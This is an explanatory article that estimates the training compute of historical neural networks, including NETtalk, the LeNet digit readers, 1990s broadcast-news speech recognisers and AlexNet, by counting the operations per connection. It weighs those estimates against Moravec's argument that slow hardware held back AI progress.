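# Training compute of neural networks from NETtalk to AlexNet

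## What training compute is and why the networks of the 1990s matter

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a neural network. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and training is the calculation that finds good values for them.

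The standard method for training neural networks was in print by 1986. Researchers soon used it to build networks that pronounced English text and read handwritten digits, but progress then stalled until 2012, when a network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. One explanation is that the method worked from the beginning but computers were too slow for it. Judging that explanation requires some knowledge of what the arithmetic does.

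### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects another. Most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are weights.

NETtalk is small enough to serve as an example. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, built it to turn written English into phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech. The input is a window of seven letters, encoded in 203 units. A middle layer of 80 "hidden" units feeds 26 output units, which describe the sound of the central letter by features such as voicing and vowel height. The network has 18,629 weights. It became known partly because people could hear it learn. Its output, played through a speech synthesiser, was babble at first and was understandable after ten passes,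 or complete runs, through a training text of 1,024 words. After 50 passes it got 95% of the phonemes right, and it got 78% right on further text from the same speaker that was not used in training.

Training repeats three steps. In the forward pass, the computer sets the input units and works out each later layer in turn. For every unit *i* it multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and squashes the sum into a value between 0 and 1:

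$$E_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j, \qquad s_i = P(E_i) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-E_i}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the output of unit *j* in the layer below and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection from *j* to *i*.

The backward pass starts from the mistakes. For an output unit with the correct value $s_i^*$, the error signal is the shortfall times the slope of the squashing function, $\delta_i = (s_i^* - s_i)\,P'(E_i)$. A hidden unit has no correct value of its own, so the computer assembles its error signal from the units above it, in proportion to the weights that link them:

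$$\delta_i = P'(E_i) \sum_j \delta_j\, w_{ji}$$

The weight update comes last and moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, $w_{ij} \leftarrow w_{ij} + \varepsilon\, \delta_i\, s_j$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the step size. Sejnowski and Rosenberg smoothed these changes over several letters and adjusted the weights after every word.

The whole procedure, called backpropagation, finds how every weight affects the error using roughly as much computation as two forward passes. Nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network would give the same information, but for NETtalk that would take more than 18,000 forward passes per example.

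*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) traces back-propagation to the control theory of the early 1960s, though few people then saw its use for machine learning. It became popular in the mid-1980s. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) distinguishes it from earlier, simpler methods by its ability to create useful new features, meaning that the hidden units come to respond to patterns that no programmer specified.

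### Convolution and shared weights

NETtalk connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. This is wasteful for images. LeCun and colleagues pointed out that a hundred hidden units attached to an image of several hundred pixels already need tens of thousands of weights. The network must also learn to detect the same pen stroke separately in every place it might occur.

A convolutional network reuses the same parameters across an image. The computer slides a small patch of weights, say 5 by 5 pixels, over the image and calculates a weighted sum at each position. The results form a "feature map", which records where a certain feature appears. The next layer averages neighbouring values, so the exact position matters less, and further layers detect combinations of features.

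Yann LeCun and others at AT&T developed the LeNet family of convolutional networks to read handwriting. The first well-known member, from 1989, read digits from zip codes on real US mail. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave the reason for its standing: Karpathy, in *Deep Neural Nets*, called it the earliest real-world application, to his knowledge, of a network trained end to end with backpropagation. A slimmer successor soon followed, which Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, trained on 9,840 digits. LeNet-5, of 1998, went into commercial machines that read bank cheques. (How many is unclear: the abstract of the 1998 paper gives several million a day, the introduction millions a month.)

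AlexNet is a much larger convolutional network from the University of Toronto. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes how Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained it to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, using 1.2 million labelled examples from the ImageNet collection. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a variant of AlexNet left the right label out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. That margin led computer vision researchers to turn to neural networks.

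A network's size can mean its number of parameters or its number of connections, and weight sharing can make the two very different. A connection is one use of a parameter to pass a signal between two units. The first layer of LeNet-5 has six patches of 25 weights, plus one extra parameter each, which makes 156 parameters. The computer applies them at 28 × 28 positions, so the layer has 122,304 connections. The amount of arithmetic depends on the number of connections, so an estimate based on parameters will be too low. For the zip-code reader with 98,442 connections and 2,578 parameters, it would be too low by a factor of 38.

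### Training compute, machine speed and running cost

*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from the AI research institute Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, counts only the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. Le Cun and colleagues made their slim network by pruning one with four times as many parameters. The count excludes the arithmetic spent on that larger network and on failed trials. It therefore doesn't capture one way slow computers may hold research back, by limiting how many ideas anyone can try.

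The count itself is simple. In the forward pass each connection costs one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, since the computer must find both the error signal for the layer below and the desired change in each weight. That gives a rule of thumb:

$$\text{training compute} \approx 2 \times \text{connections} \times 3 \times \text{examples} \times \text{passes}$$

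The rule ignores the computation needed to update the weights, which is reasonable when each update covers a large batch of examples. Networks of the 1980s often updated far more frequently, which adds computation. In NETtalk, a saving in the first layer offsets this, because about 16,000 of the weights connect the letters to the hidden units and no error signal has to be passed back to the letters. For a first layer with frequent updates, Epoch AI still estimates that the backward pass takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the factor of three still holds.

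Machine speed, unlike training compute, is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Multiplying the peak speed by the training time and by the utilisation, the share of the peak that the run achieves, gives the training compute. Counting operations gives the same total in principle, and Epoch AI often finds this method more useful for older research.

A slow machine can therefore reach any total if it runs long enough, so training compute depends partly on how long researchers are willing to wait. Those waits were surprisingly similar across the period. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained a network with a seven-letter window in "a few days". The small zip-code reader took about three days on a Sun workstation. AlexNet took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel, and Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that its size was limited mainly by GPU memory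 and by the training time they would tolerate. If researchers in both periods would wait only about a week, the difference in training compute between them comes almost entirely from the machines.

Running a trained network takes far less computation than training it, because each answer takes a single forward pass. A computer that runs a network easily may therefore be far too slow to train it. Le Cun and colleagues moved their finished digit reader to a signal-processing chip, which classified more than 30 digits a second. At that rate it used about a quarter of the chip's peak speed, which is not unusual. Training had taken 30 passes through the 9,840 examples, which by the rule above is as much arithmetic as classifying nearly 900,000 digits.

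### The compute-bottleneck thesis

The compute-bottleneck thesis is that AI progress was slow mainly because computers were too slow. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was one of its most forceful advocates. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) argues that the performance of AI programs tends to improve at the rate that researchers get faster hardware. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online chapter from the same year, states more bluntly that the arrival of intelligent machines is "paced by the growth of computing power".

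Moravec argued that AI had improved far less than computers since the 1950s because AI researchers never got the benefit of the extra computing power. By his account, general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to individual AI programs stayed close to 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). In the 1950s, a few AI centres had owned some of the largest computers in existence. Funding then tightened and the number of research groups grew, so groups bought cheaper machines rather than more powerful ones. For most of the 1970s, AI researchers mainly used the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s, many groups bought VAX computers for $100,000, which also gave 1 MIPS, and a few years later a $10,000 Sun workstation gave about the same. Sejnowski and Rosenberg ran their NETtalk simulator on a VAX during this period.

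By 1990 a $1,000 personal computer delivered 1 MIPS, and AI researchers had no cheaper kind of machine to move to. According to Moravec, the computing power available to each AI program then doubled yearly, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. He saw immediate improvements in programs that read text, recognised speech and steered vehicles. Of these tasks, character recognition is the closest to neural networks. At 10 MIPS, good programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters and learned very little. Above 100 MIPS, new programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

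Moravec used chess as a rough control group. Computer companies lent their best machines to chess programmers throughout the lean decades, and chess programs improved steadily until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. He credited this progress to a few good ideas and, above all, to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences examined. The comparison is suggestive, but chess is a favourable case because a program that searches more positions plays better almost automatically. Extra speed may not improve vision or speech as directly.

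John McCarthy, a founder of the field and Moravec's adviser, held the opposing view. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled McCarthy writing in many essays that existing computers were sufficient and that what was missing was theoretical breakthroughs. The economist Robin Hanson raised a different difficulty in an exchange about the 1998 article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). He asked whose computer was supposed to set the pace. If it was the median researcher's, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everybody else. If it was the most powerful machine available to any AI researcher, then a typical figure of 1 MIPS is little evidence of what held the field back.

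Moravec's history doesn't show whether hardware or ideas drove progress, since both improved in the 1990s. A better test would hold the method roughly fixed while computing power grew, and neural networks come close to this. Backpropagation was public by 1986 and had been used to train a convolutional network by 1989. AlexNet used the same algorithm and broad design. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that progress stalled after the early 1990s, and that by 2008 many researchers had switched to more elegant methods such as support vector machines. On McCarthy's view, the revival should have required a new theory, but AlexNet contained no idea on the scale of Newton's or Einstein's.

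### Size and sufficiency

The compute gap, meaning the ratio of AlexNet's training compute to that of an earlier network, was certainly large. For the small zip-code reader, a rough estimate puts it at about a million. Hanson's point applies here too, since a typical network of the 1990s may have used far less compute than the best machines allowed. If a determined laboratory could have come near AlexNet's total in 1995, slow hardware does not explain the wait for AlexNet.

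A large gap in compute shows at most that the extra compute was necessary, so it is harder to tell whether closing the gap would have been enough. AlexNet also had more data. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained it on 1.2 million labelled images and reported that, until shortly before 2012, labelled collections held only tens of thousands. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, they blamed the disappointments of the 1980s on a lack of both data and compute, writing that deep networks had needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

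The methods had also changed, and their effects are hard to separate from those of compute. AlexNet's units pass on any positive sum unchanged and turn negative sums into zero. On a smaller image task, a network of such units reached a given training error six times faster than one with an older, S-shaped function, so the change shortened training much as a faster computer would. Dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, roughly doubled the number of steps. It was still worth using because it curbs overfitting, the tendency of a large network to fit its training examples and then do badly on new ones. A 1990s laboratory with AlexNet's compute would still have needed a million labelled photographs. Without dropout or a substitute, a network with 60 million parameters would have overfitted even those.

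## Counting the operations behind NETtalk, LeNet and AlexNet

Comparing AlexNet with earlier networks requires a training-compute total for each. Researchers seldom published these totals before the 2010s, but they usually described a network's layers and gave the number of training examples and passes. These details are enough to calculate the total, at roughly six operations per connection per example in each pass. Many researchers also reported the machine and the training time, which can be used to check the result. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, compared digit-reading programs on training time as well as accuracy.

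### The cost of a connection

Witbrock and Zagha (1989), in *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, worked out the amount of computation per connection to predict how fast their program would run. The GF11 was an experimental IBM supercomputer with 566 processors, and they used NETtalk to measure its speed.

For most connections their count matches the rule of thumb, with two operations forward and four backward. Connections from the input units pass no error signal back and need only four operations in all. If a network has $W$ connections and $W_1$ of them are in the first layer, one example costs

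$$4W_1 + 6\,(W - W_1)\ \text{FLOP}$$

The version of NETtalk that Witbrock and Zagha ran had 60 hidden units and 13,826 connections, 12,240 of them in the first layer. It therefore needed an average of 4.23 operations per connection, well below six. NETtalk is an extreme case, as the same formula gives 5.4 for the 1989 zip-code reader, 5.3 for LeNet-5 and 5.7 for AlexNet.

Witbrock and Zagha ignored the squashing function because a network typically has far more weights than units. That is safe for NETtalk, which has about 170 connections per calculating unit, but less safe for early convolutional networks. Le Cun and colleagues' slimmer digit reader has only about 26 per unit, so a squashing function that takes ten or twenty operations would add roughly 10% to the total. Together with the weight updates, this roughly offsets the first-layer saving, so six operations per connection is a reasonable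 round figure for all the networks here.

### Speed, time and utilisation

The weak point of working from a machine's speed and the training time is the utilisation, which outsiders usually have to guess.

We can calculate the GF11's utilisation rather than guess it. Each processor could do 20 million operations per second, and 356 of them were working in August 1989, for a combined peak of 7.1 billion FLOP/s. Around 1990, researchers measured training speed in millions of connection updates per second (MCUPS), where one update covers the forward and backward pass. The GF11 reached 901 MCUPS on NETtalk. At 4.23 operations per connection, that is 3.8 billion FLOP/s, or 54% of its peak.

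Witbrock and Zagha reached that figure only after improving their routines, whose first versions typically ran at less than half of the best possible speed. They also chose a form of training that suited the machine. Each processor kept its own copy of the network and worked through its own share of the examples, and the processors exchanged weight changes only once per pass through 12,022 examples. With 512 processors this gave 1,231 MCUPS. Some of those processors were faulty, so the results were wrong, but the timing was real. Witbrock and Zagha estimated that updating the weights after every 512 examples would cut the speed to about 180 MCUPS, because the processors would spend most of their time communicating. Utilisation would drop from 51% to 7%.

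When a network's size is unknown, its training compute can still be estimated from the machine's speed and the training time. Before the GF11 project, Witbrock had helped train networks to recognise spoken digits, and a typical run took about a week on a Convex C-1. The report on the GF11 omits the size of those networks, but it lists the Convex at 1.8 million connection updates per second (MCUPS) on NETtalk. At that speed, a week of training is about a trillion connection updates, or roughly 5 × 10¹² FLOP. That would be twice the total for LeNet-5, which came out nine years later. The speech networks had feedback connections and may have run at a different speed, so the estimate is only accurate to within a factor of a few.

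### NETtalk

Sejnowski and Rosenberg counted 18,629 weights in NETtalk, including a threshold for every unit. The 203 thresholds on the input units have no effect, since the text sets those units directly, but leaving them out lowers the count by only 1%.

The number of examples is less certain, because the size of the training text is on record only in words. It was 1,024 words of a child's informal speech, with a symbol to mark each word boundary, and the network learned an output for those symbols as well as for the letters. If a word averages five characters, including the boundary, then one pass has about 5,100 examples and 50 passes have about 256,000:

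$$6 \times 18{,}629 \times 256{,}000 \approx 3 \times 10^{10}\ \text{FLOP}$$

NETtalk's training took about 5.6 operations per weight for each letter, not far below six. The first layer brings the average down to 4.23, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg's program also kept a smoothed average of the change for each weight, which takes about one more multiplication per weight for every letter. Adjusting all the weights after every word adds another 0.4 operations per weight per letter.

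The reported speed supports the guess about word length. On a VAX 11/780, a network with 10,000 weights trained on about two letters per second. If speed is inversely proportional to the number of weights, NETtalk would have trained on just over one letter per second. At that rate, 256,000 letters would have taken 2.8 days, which is consistent with the "few days" that Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported.

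According to Wikipedia's *NETtalk (artificial neural network)*, the original program ran on a Ridge 32 computer and took 0.275 seconds per learning step. At that speed, the same run would have taken about 20 hours. Wikipedia converts this speed to 0.07 MCUPS, whereas Witbrock and Zagha listed the Ridge at 0.05, probably because the two figures assume different networks. Dividing 18,629 connections by 0.275 seconds gives the higher number, and dividing 13,826 connections gives the lower one. Speeds from this period often involve unstated differences like this, and Witbrock and Zagha warned that the unit had no standard definition.

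It is less clear whether to count multiplications by zero. NETtalk's input has seven groups of 29 units, and only one unit in each group is on at a time. The other 196 units are zero, and a program that skipped them would need about a seventh of the arithmetic. Sejnowski and Rosenberg's simulator almost certainly didn't skip them. It processed two letters per second on a VAX, which ran about a million instructions per second. That works out to some 50 instructions per weight, which is plausible for a program that processes every weight. The usual convention is to count the operations the machine carried out, so the total needs no correction.

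The choice of run affects the compute estimate more than any of this. Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained many versions of NETtalk, and the one that learned a child's speech took relatively little compute. They also trained a network with 120 hidden units on the 1,000 most common English words. *NetTalk Corpus*, the documentation for the data set in Scott Fahlman's benchmark collection, gives 30,000 word presentations for that stage. The network then made five passes through a 20,000-word dictionary. If dictionary words average seven letters, the whole run took about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. A network with two hidden layers made 55 passes through the common words and then 11 through the dictionary, for a total of about 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Estimates for "NETtalk" can therefore range from 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to almost ten times as much.

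### The zip-code reader of 1989

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network with 64,660 connections and 9,760 parameters. Both numbers follow from the design. The first layer has 12 feature maps of 8 × 8 units, and each unit takes input from a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. Each unit also has a bias, an adjustable constant that acts as a threshold, which brings the layer to 19,968 connections. The second layer has 12 maps of 4 × 4 units, and each unit takes input from 5 × 5 patches in eight of the first layer's maps, which adds 38,592 connections. A layer of 30 units, each linked to the whole layer below, adds 5,790, and the ten output units add 310.

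Training took 23 passes through 7,291 images, so the network saw 167,693 examples:

$$6 \times 64{,}660 \times 167{,}693 \approx 6.5 \times 10^{10}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Using the 9,760 parameters instead of the connections would give just under 10¹⁰ FLOP, almost seven times too low. The two convolutional layers have nine-tenths of the connections but only 38% of the parameters.

The run took three days on a Sun-4/260 workstation, which implies an average of 0.25 million FLOP/s. According to a description quoted in Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1*, the machine had a 16.67 MHz processor, so it completed one useful operation about every 66 clock cycles. This was normal for the time. The run averaged 0.042 million connection updates per second (MCUPS), and Witbrock and Zagha list an older Sun with a floating-point accelerator at 0.034 MCUPS and a DEC 8600 at 0.06.

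For the slimmer successor, 98,442 connections, 9,840 digits and 30 passes come to 1.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Training also took about three days, on a SPARCstation 1, which implies a speed of 0.67 million FLOP/s, or 2.7 times that of the Sun-4/260. The newer machine, the new version of the simulation software and the imprecision of "about 3 days" may all contribute to the difference, but it isn't possible to say how much each does. This check would reveal a tenfold error in the count but could easily miss a threefold one.

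### LeNet-5

LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) described LeNet-5 layer by layer, so its connections are easy to add up.

| Layer of LeNet-5 | Connections | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 122,304 | 156 |
| First averaging layer | 5,880 | 12 |
| Second convolution | 151,600 | 1,516 |
| Second averaging layer | 2,000 | 32 |
| Third convolution | 48,120 | 48,120 |
| Fully connected layer | 10,164 | 10,164 |
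| Output | 840 | 0 (fixed by hand) |
| Total | 340,908 | 60,000 |

The training set was MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, and LeNet-5 went through it 20 times:

$$6 \times 340{,}908 \times 60{,}000 \times 20 \approx 2.5 \times 10^{12}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is nearly 40 times the total for the first zip-code reader. The network is only five times larger, and most of the remaining increase comes from the number of examples, which rose from 168,000 to 1.2 million.

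Training took two to three days on one 200 MHz R10000 processor in a Silicon Graphics server, which implies an average of 9 to 14 million FLOP/s. The processor could start one addition and one multiplication per clock cycle, for a peak of 400 million FLOP/s, so utilisation was about 3%.

Utilisation was probably this low because the program was slow. LeNet-5's layers are small, and LeCun and colleagues ran a general-purpose simulator that nobody had tuned to the processor in the way Witbrock and Zagha tuned theirs to the GF11. Training compute as usually defined excludes measuring the error, which would add almost 40% to the arithmetic if done on all 70,000 training and test images after each pass. Including it would still leave utilisation below 5%.

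LeNet-5 shows how the speed method can go wrong. Someone who knew only the processor and the training time, and assumed 30% utilisation, would estimate 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, which is ten times too high. For networks whose layers are on record, counting operations is the better method, and training time is useful mainly for catching large errors.

### AlexNet

AlexNet has about 2,000 times as many connections as LeNet-5. The table uses the layer sizes given by Krizhevsky and colleagues. It leaves biases out of the connection counts, where they make no visible difference.

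| Layer of AlexNet | Connections (millions) | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 105 | 0.03 |
| Convolution 2 | 224 | 0.3 |
| Convolution 3 | 150 | 0.9 |
| Convolution 4 | 112 | 0.7 |
| Convolution 5 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Fully connected 1 | 38 | 38 |
| Fully connected 2 | 17 | 17 |
| Output | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 724 | 61 |

AlexNet's convolutional layers do 92% of the arithmetic with 4% of the parameters, so an estimate of compute based on the parameter count would be too low by a factor of 12.

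In the original paper, Krizhevsky and colleagues gave AlexNet's first layer 253,440 units, but 96 feature maps of 55 × 55 make 290,400, which is the number that fits the layer above. Using 253,440 would lower the total operation count by less than 2%.

Training took roughly 90 passes through 1.2 million images:

$$6 \times 7.24 \times 10^{8} \times 1.2 \times 10^{6} \times 90 \approx 4.7 \times 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP}$$

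OpenAI and Epoch AI have published estimates for AlexNet that also come to about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. Their agreement is limited support for the figure, because anyone who counts operations from the same layer sizes should get the same answer.

The hardware provides a more independent check. Krizhevsky and colleagues used two GTX 580 graphics processors, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. Over five to six days, the pair could have done between 1.4 and 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations at full speed. The count implies a utilisation of 29% to 34%, which is believable for code that Krizhevsky had written specially for these chips. A total more than about three times higher would exceed what the hardware could do.

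The counts and times are listed below with the average speed over each whole run. For NETtalk, the time is the one calculated from the VAX's speed.

| Network | Connections | Examples seen | Training compute (FLOP) | Machine and time | Implied speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk, child's speech | 18,629 | about 256,000 | 3 × 10¹⁰ | VAX 11/780, 2.8 days | 0.12 million |
| Zip-code reader, 1989 | 64,660 | 167,693 | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | Sun-4/260, 3 days | 0.25 million |
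| Slimmer digit reader | 98,442 | 295,200 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | SPARCstation 1, 3 days | 0.67 million |
| LeNet-5 | 340,908 | 1.2 million | 2.5 × 10¹² | R10000, 2–3 days | 9–14 million |
| AlexNet | 724 million | 108 million | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | Two GTX 580s, 5–6 days | about 1 trillion |

### How far off the totals could be

The arithmetic per example is probably right to within a factor of two for every network in the table. It is least certain for the two digit-reading networks from around 1989, which Le Cun and colleagues trained with a "second-order" version of backpropagation. This method estimates the curvature of the error with respect to each weight and uses it to set the step sizes. Estimating the curvatures takes about as much work as another backward pass. If the program did this for every example, it would use about ten operations per connection instead of six. For LeNet-5 the extra computation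 was negligible, because LeCun and colleagues estimated the curvatures from only 500 images before each pass through the training set.

Training compute depends on how many examples the network processed, counting repeats, however many different ones were available. LeCun and colleagues got their best result from a single LeNet-5 by adding 540,000 artificially distorted digits to the 60,000 originals. They kept the length of training the same, so the network processed each of the 600,000 images only about twice. The total therefore stays at 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP, a tenth of what 20 passes through the larger set would have required. Krizhevsky and colleagues also varied their images, by cropping and mirroring them at random. An ordinary processor prepared these variants while the graphics processors worked on the previous batch.

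The amount of useful work in a FLOP also varies. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added random noise to NETtalk's weights and found that the trained network needed only about four bits per weight to perform normally. Computers of the time used at least 32 bits, as did AlexNet's graphics processors. Four bits would not have been enough for training, which needs finer steps than running the network does. Still, a count of 32-bit operations may exaggerate what the task required. Precision was much the same in 1987 and 2012, so it hardly affects comparisons within the period.

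The largest omission from these counts is repeated training runs. The AlexNet total covers a single network, which had an error rate of 18.2% on the contest's measure. The winning 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. Five were similar to the one in the table, and the other two had an extra layer and were first trained on a much larger set of 15 million images. The winning entry therefore took at least 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training on the larger set probably added a good deal more, but the number of passes through it is not on record. A single network would still have beaten the runner-up's 26.2%, so 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP is a fair figure for the compute needed to win.

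Nobody recorded how many failed or exploratory runs preceded any of these networks. Only NETtalk's published experiments give some idea, and the variants that Sejnowski and Rosenberg described together took many times as much compute as the best-known run.

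## The largest networks before AlexNet and the size of the gap

Training AlexNet took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 16 million times as much as NETtalk (7.2 orders of magnitude), 7 million times as much as the 1989 zip-code reader (6.9) and 190,000 times as much as LeNet-5 (5.3). People remember those earlier networks for what they did first, but LeNet-5 was far from the largest of its day. In the year it came out, a speech recognition group trained a network with about 2,000 times as much compute as LeNet-5.

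Some famous networks were smaller still. ALVINN, which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989, steered a van along a road. Its inputs were a coarse camera image of 30 × 32 points, an 8 × 32 image from a laser range finder and one unit for the brightness of the road. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units and 46 outputs, most of which stood for steering directions, so the network had about 36,600 connections. Pomerleau trained it with 40 passes through 1,200 simulated road images:

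$$6 \times 36{,}600 \times 1{,}200 \times 40 \approx 10^{10}\ \text{FLOP}$$

This is a third of NETtalk's total and widens the gap to 7.7 orders of magnitude.

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed in the early 1990s, learned backgammon by playing against itself. Its training took about 10¹³ FLOP, four times as much as LeNet-5. Most of that compute was for evaluating the candidate moves at each turn rather than adjusting the weights.

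### Speech recognition in 1998

Speech offered far more training data than handwriting. A speech recogniser of this kind cuts a recording into short frames, and the network estimates how likely each sound of the language is in each frame. A separate search program then finds the most probable sequence of words. An existing recogniser can label the frames automatically by lining up a written transcript with the sound. With a new frame every 16 milliseconds, one hour of speech yields 225,000 labelled examples, nearly four times as many as the whole MNIST training set.

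The speech networks that Witbrock helped to train in the 1980s had probably already used about twice as much compute as LeNet-5. The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley used much more. In *Size matters*, Ellis and Morgan (1999) studied how a speech recogniser's error rate depends on the size of its network and training set. Their very simple networks had a window of nine frames as input, one large hidden layer and 54 outputs, one for each phonetic category. The experiment, detailed in *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (Robinson, Cook and colleagues, 2000), covered every combination of four network sizes, from 500 to 4,000 hidden units, and four amounts of American broadcast news, from about 9 to 74 hours.

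Thirteen numbers describe the sound in each frame, so the nine-frame window has 117 inputs. The largest network therefore had 4,000 × (117 + 54), or 684,000, connections, leaving out biases. The 74 hours contain 16.7 million frames, so one pass took

$$6 \times 684{,}000 \times 1.67 \times 10^{7} \approx 6.8 \times 10^{13}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A talk by Ellis (1998), *Speech Recognition at ICSI*, has rounder figures of 800,000 parameters and 16 million examples, which would make the total about 10% higher.

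The number of passes is less certain, but a follow-up experiment gives some idea of it. The group doubled the hidden layer to 8,000 units and trained the network on 142 hours of speech. This network used a different description of the sound, with 28 numbers per frame, so it had 252 inputs and 2.45 million connections. That agrees with the "about 2.5 million parameters" that Robinson and colleagues give. Ellis (1998) put the 142 hours at 32 million training examples, so one pass made 32 million updates to each of the 2.45 million weights, or 7.8 × 10¹³ updates in total. Robinson and colleagues put the whole run at some 10¹⁵ parameter updates, which would be about 13 passes, but their figure is rounded, and eight passes would also round to it.

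At 8 to 13 passes, the 8,000-unit network would have used 4 to 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. If the 4,000-unit network made about as many passes, it used 5 to 9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. AlexNet took roughly 700 times as much compute as the smaller network and about 100 times as much as the larger one. The gap between 1998 and 2012 is then two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five if LeNet-5 is the 1998 baseline.

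The training time makes this total believable. The 8,000-unit network took 21 days to train on special-purpose hardware. At 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, that is an average of 2.8 billion operations per second, or about 460 million connection updates per second, half the rate the GF11 had reached on NETtalk nine years earlier. The number of passes can't be determined from the training times, though. *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort* (Ellis, 1998) reports that a 4,000-unit network with half the data took 7 days. Each pass of the larger run involved almost four times as much work, but the run took only three times as long, so either the larger network made better use of the hardware or it needed fewer passes.

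The speech network used more training compute than LeNet-5 mostly because of its hardware. It trained for about eight times as long, on equipment that did about 240 times as much useful arithmetic per second.

The speech network processed more training examples than AlexNet, between 250 and 420 million counting repeats, compared with AlexNet's 108 million. Neighbouring speech examples share eight of their nine frames, however, so they are much less varied than the same number of photographs. AlexNet needed more compute because it had about 300 times as many connections. The compute used in the whole three-week speech run would have been enough for roughly one of AlexNet's 90 passes through its training images.

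### What the extra computation bought

The ICSI experiments are also early evidence on whether a plain neural network improves with more compute. Robinson and colleagues write that they and others had doubted whether their networks could make use of large amounts of speech. In Ellis's September talk, a network with 200,000 parameters and 4 million examples had a word error rate (mistakes divided by words spoken) of 40%. A network with four times as many of each, and so sixteen times as much arithmetic per pass through the examples, had a rate of 33%.

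Error fell most when the network and the training set grew together. Training time depends on the product of their sizes, so a group with fixed computer time has to choose between a larger network and more data. Ellis and Morgan found that the best balance was about 25 training examples per parameter, and that doubling the network and the training set brought smaller improvements for the largest systems.

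Ellis reported these results for networks that used the 28-number description of the sound. The last column gives the error rate after combining each network with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier frames.

| Hidden units | Hours of speech | Training time | Word error rate alone | Word error rate in combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 | 4 days | 38.6% | 30.4% |
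| 4,000 | 74 | 7 days | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 | 21 days | 31.6% | 26.8% |

The second step helped at least as much as the first, so there is no sign of diminishing returns here. But the 8,000-unit network also had better labels. The group used each new network to realign the transcripts with the sound, then trained the next one on the improved labels. One such realignment had already reduced the 2,000-unit network's error rate from 39.4% to 38.6% with no change in size. Some of the last improvement in the table therefore probably comes from the labels, but it isn't possible to say how much.

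The extra compute did not make the system competitive. In the official evaluation of November 1998, the complete system had word error rates of 21.7% and 20.0% on the two test sets. Six of the nine teams did better, and the best results were 13.8% and 12.4%. The leading teams modeled the sounds with Gaussian mixtures, a conventional statistical method, instead of neural networks.

In the table, each step took about four times as much arithmetic per pass and reduced errors by about 10%. As a rough guess, three or four more steps would have matched AlexNet's compute and, if each had reduced errors by the same proportion, cut them by another quarter to a third. The best rival systems already made over a third fewer errors. Each step would also have doubled the amount of speech needed, bringing it to well over 1,000 hours, and the group had only 142 in 1998. So a hundred times more compute might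 have brought these networks close to the leaders, but probably not past them, and only with much more data.

### The mid-2000s

Speech researchers had that much data by 2004. Stolcke, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *Recent Innovations in Speech-to-Text Transcription at SRI-ICSI-UW*, describe a recogniser for telephone conversations that ICSI built with SRI International, a research institute in California, and the University of Washington. It included four large networks, two for male and two for female speakers. Each had about 8 million weights and 360 million training frames, so a single pass for one network took

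$$6 \times 8 \times 10^{6} \times 3.6 \times 10^{8} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP}$$

One pass therefore took about three times as much computation as the entire 1998 run. Extrapolating from smaller experiments, Stolcke and colleagues expected the full training to take 18 months. A larger training set calls for a larger network, so the computation grows almost as the square of the amount of data.

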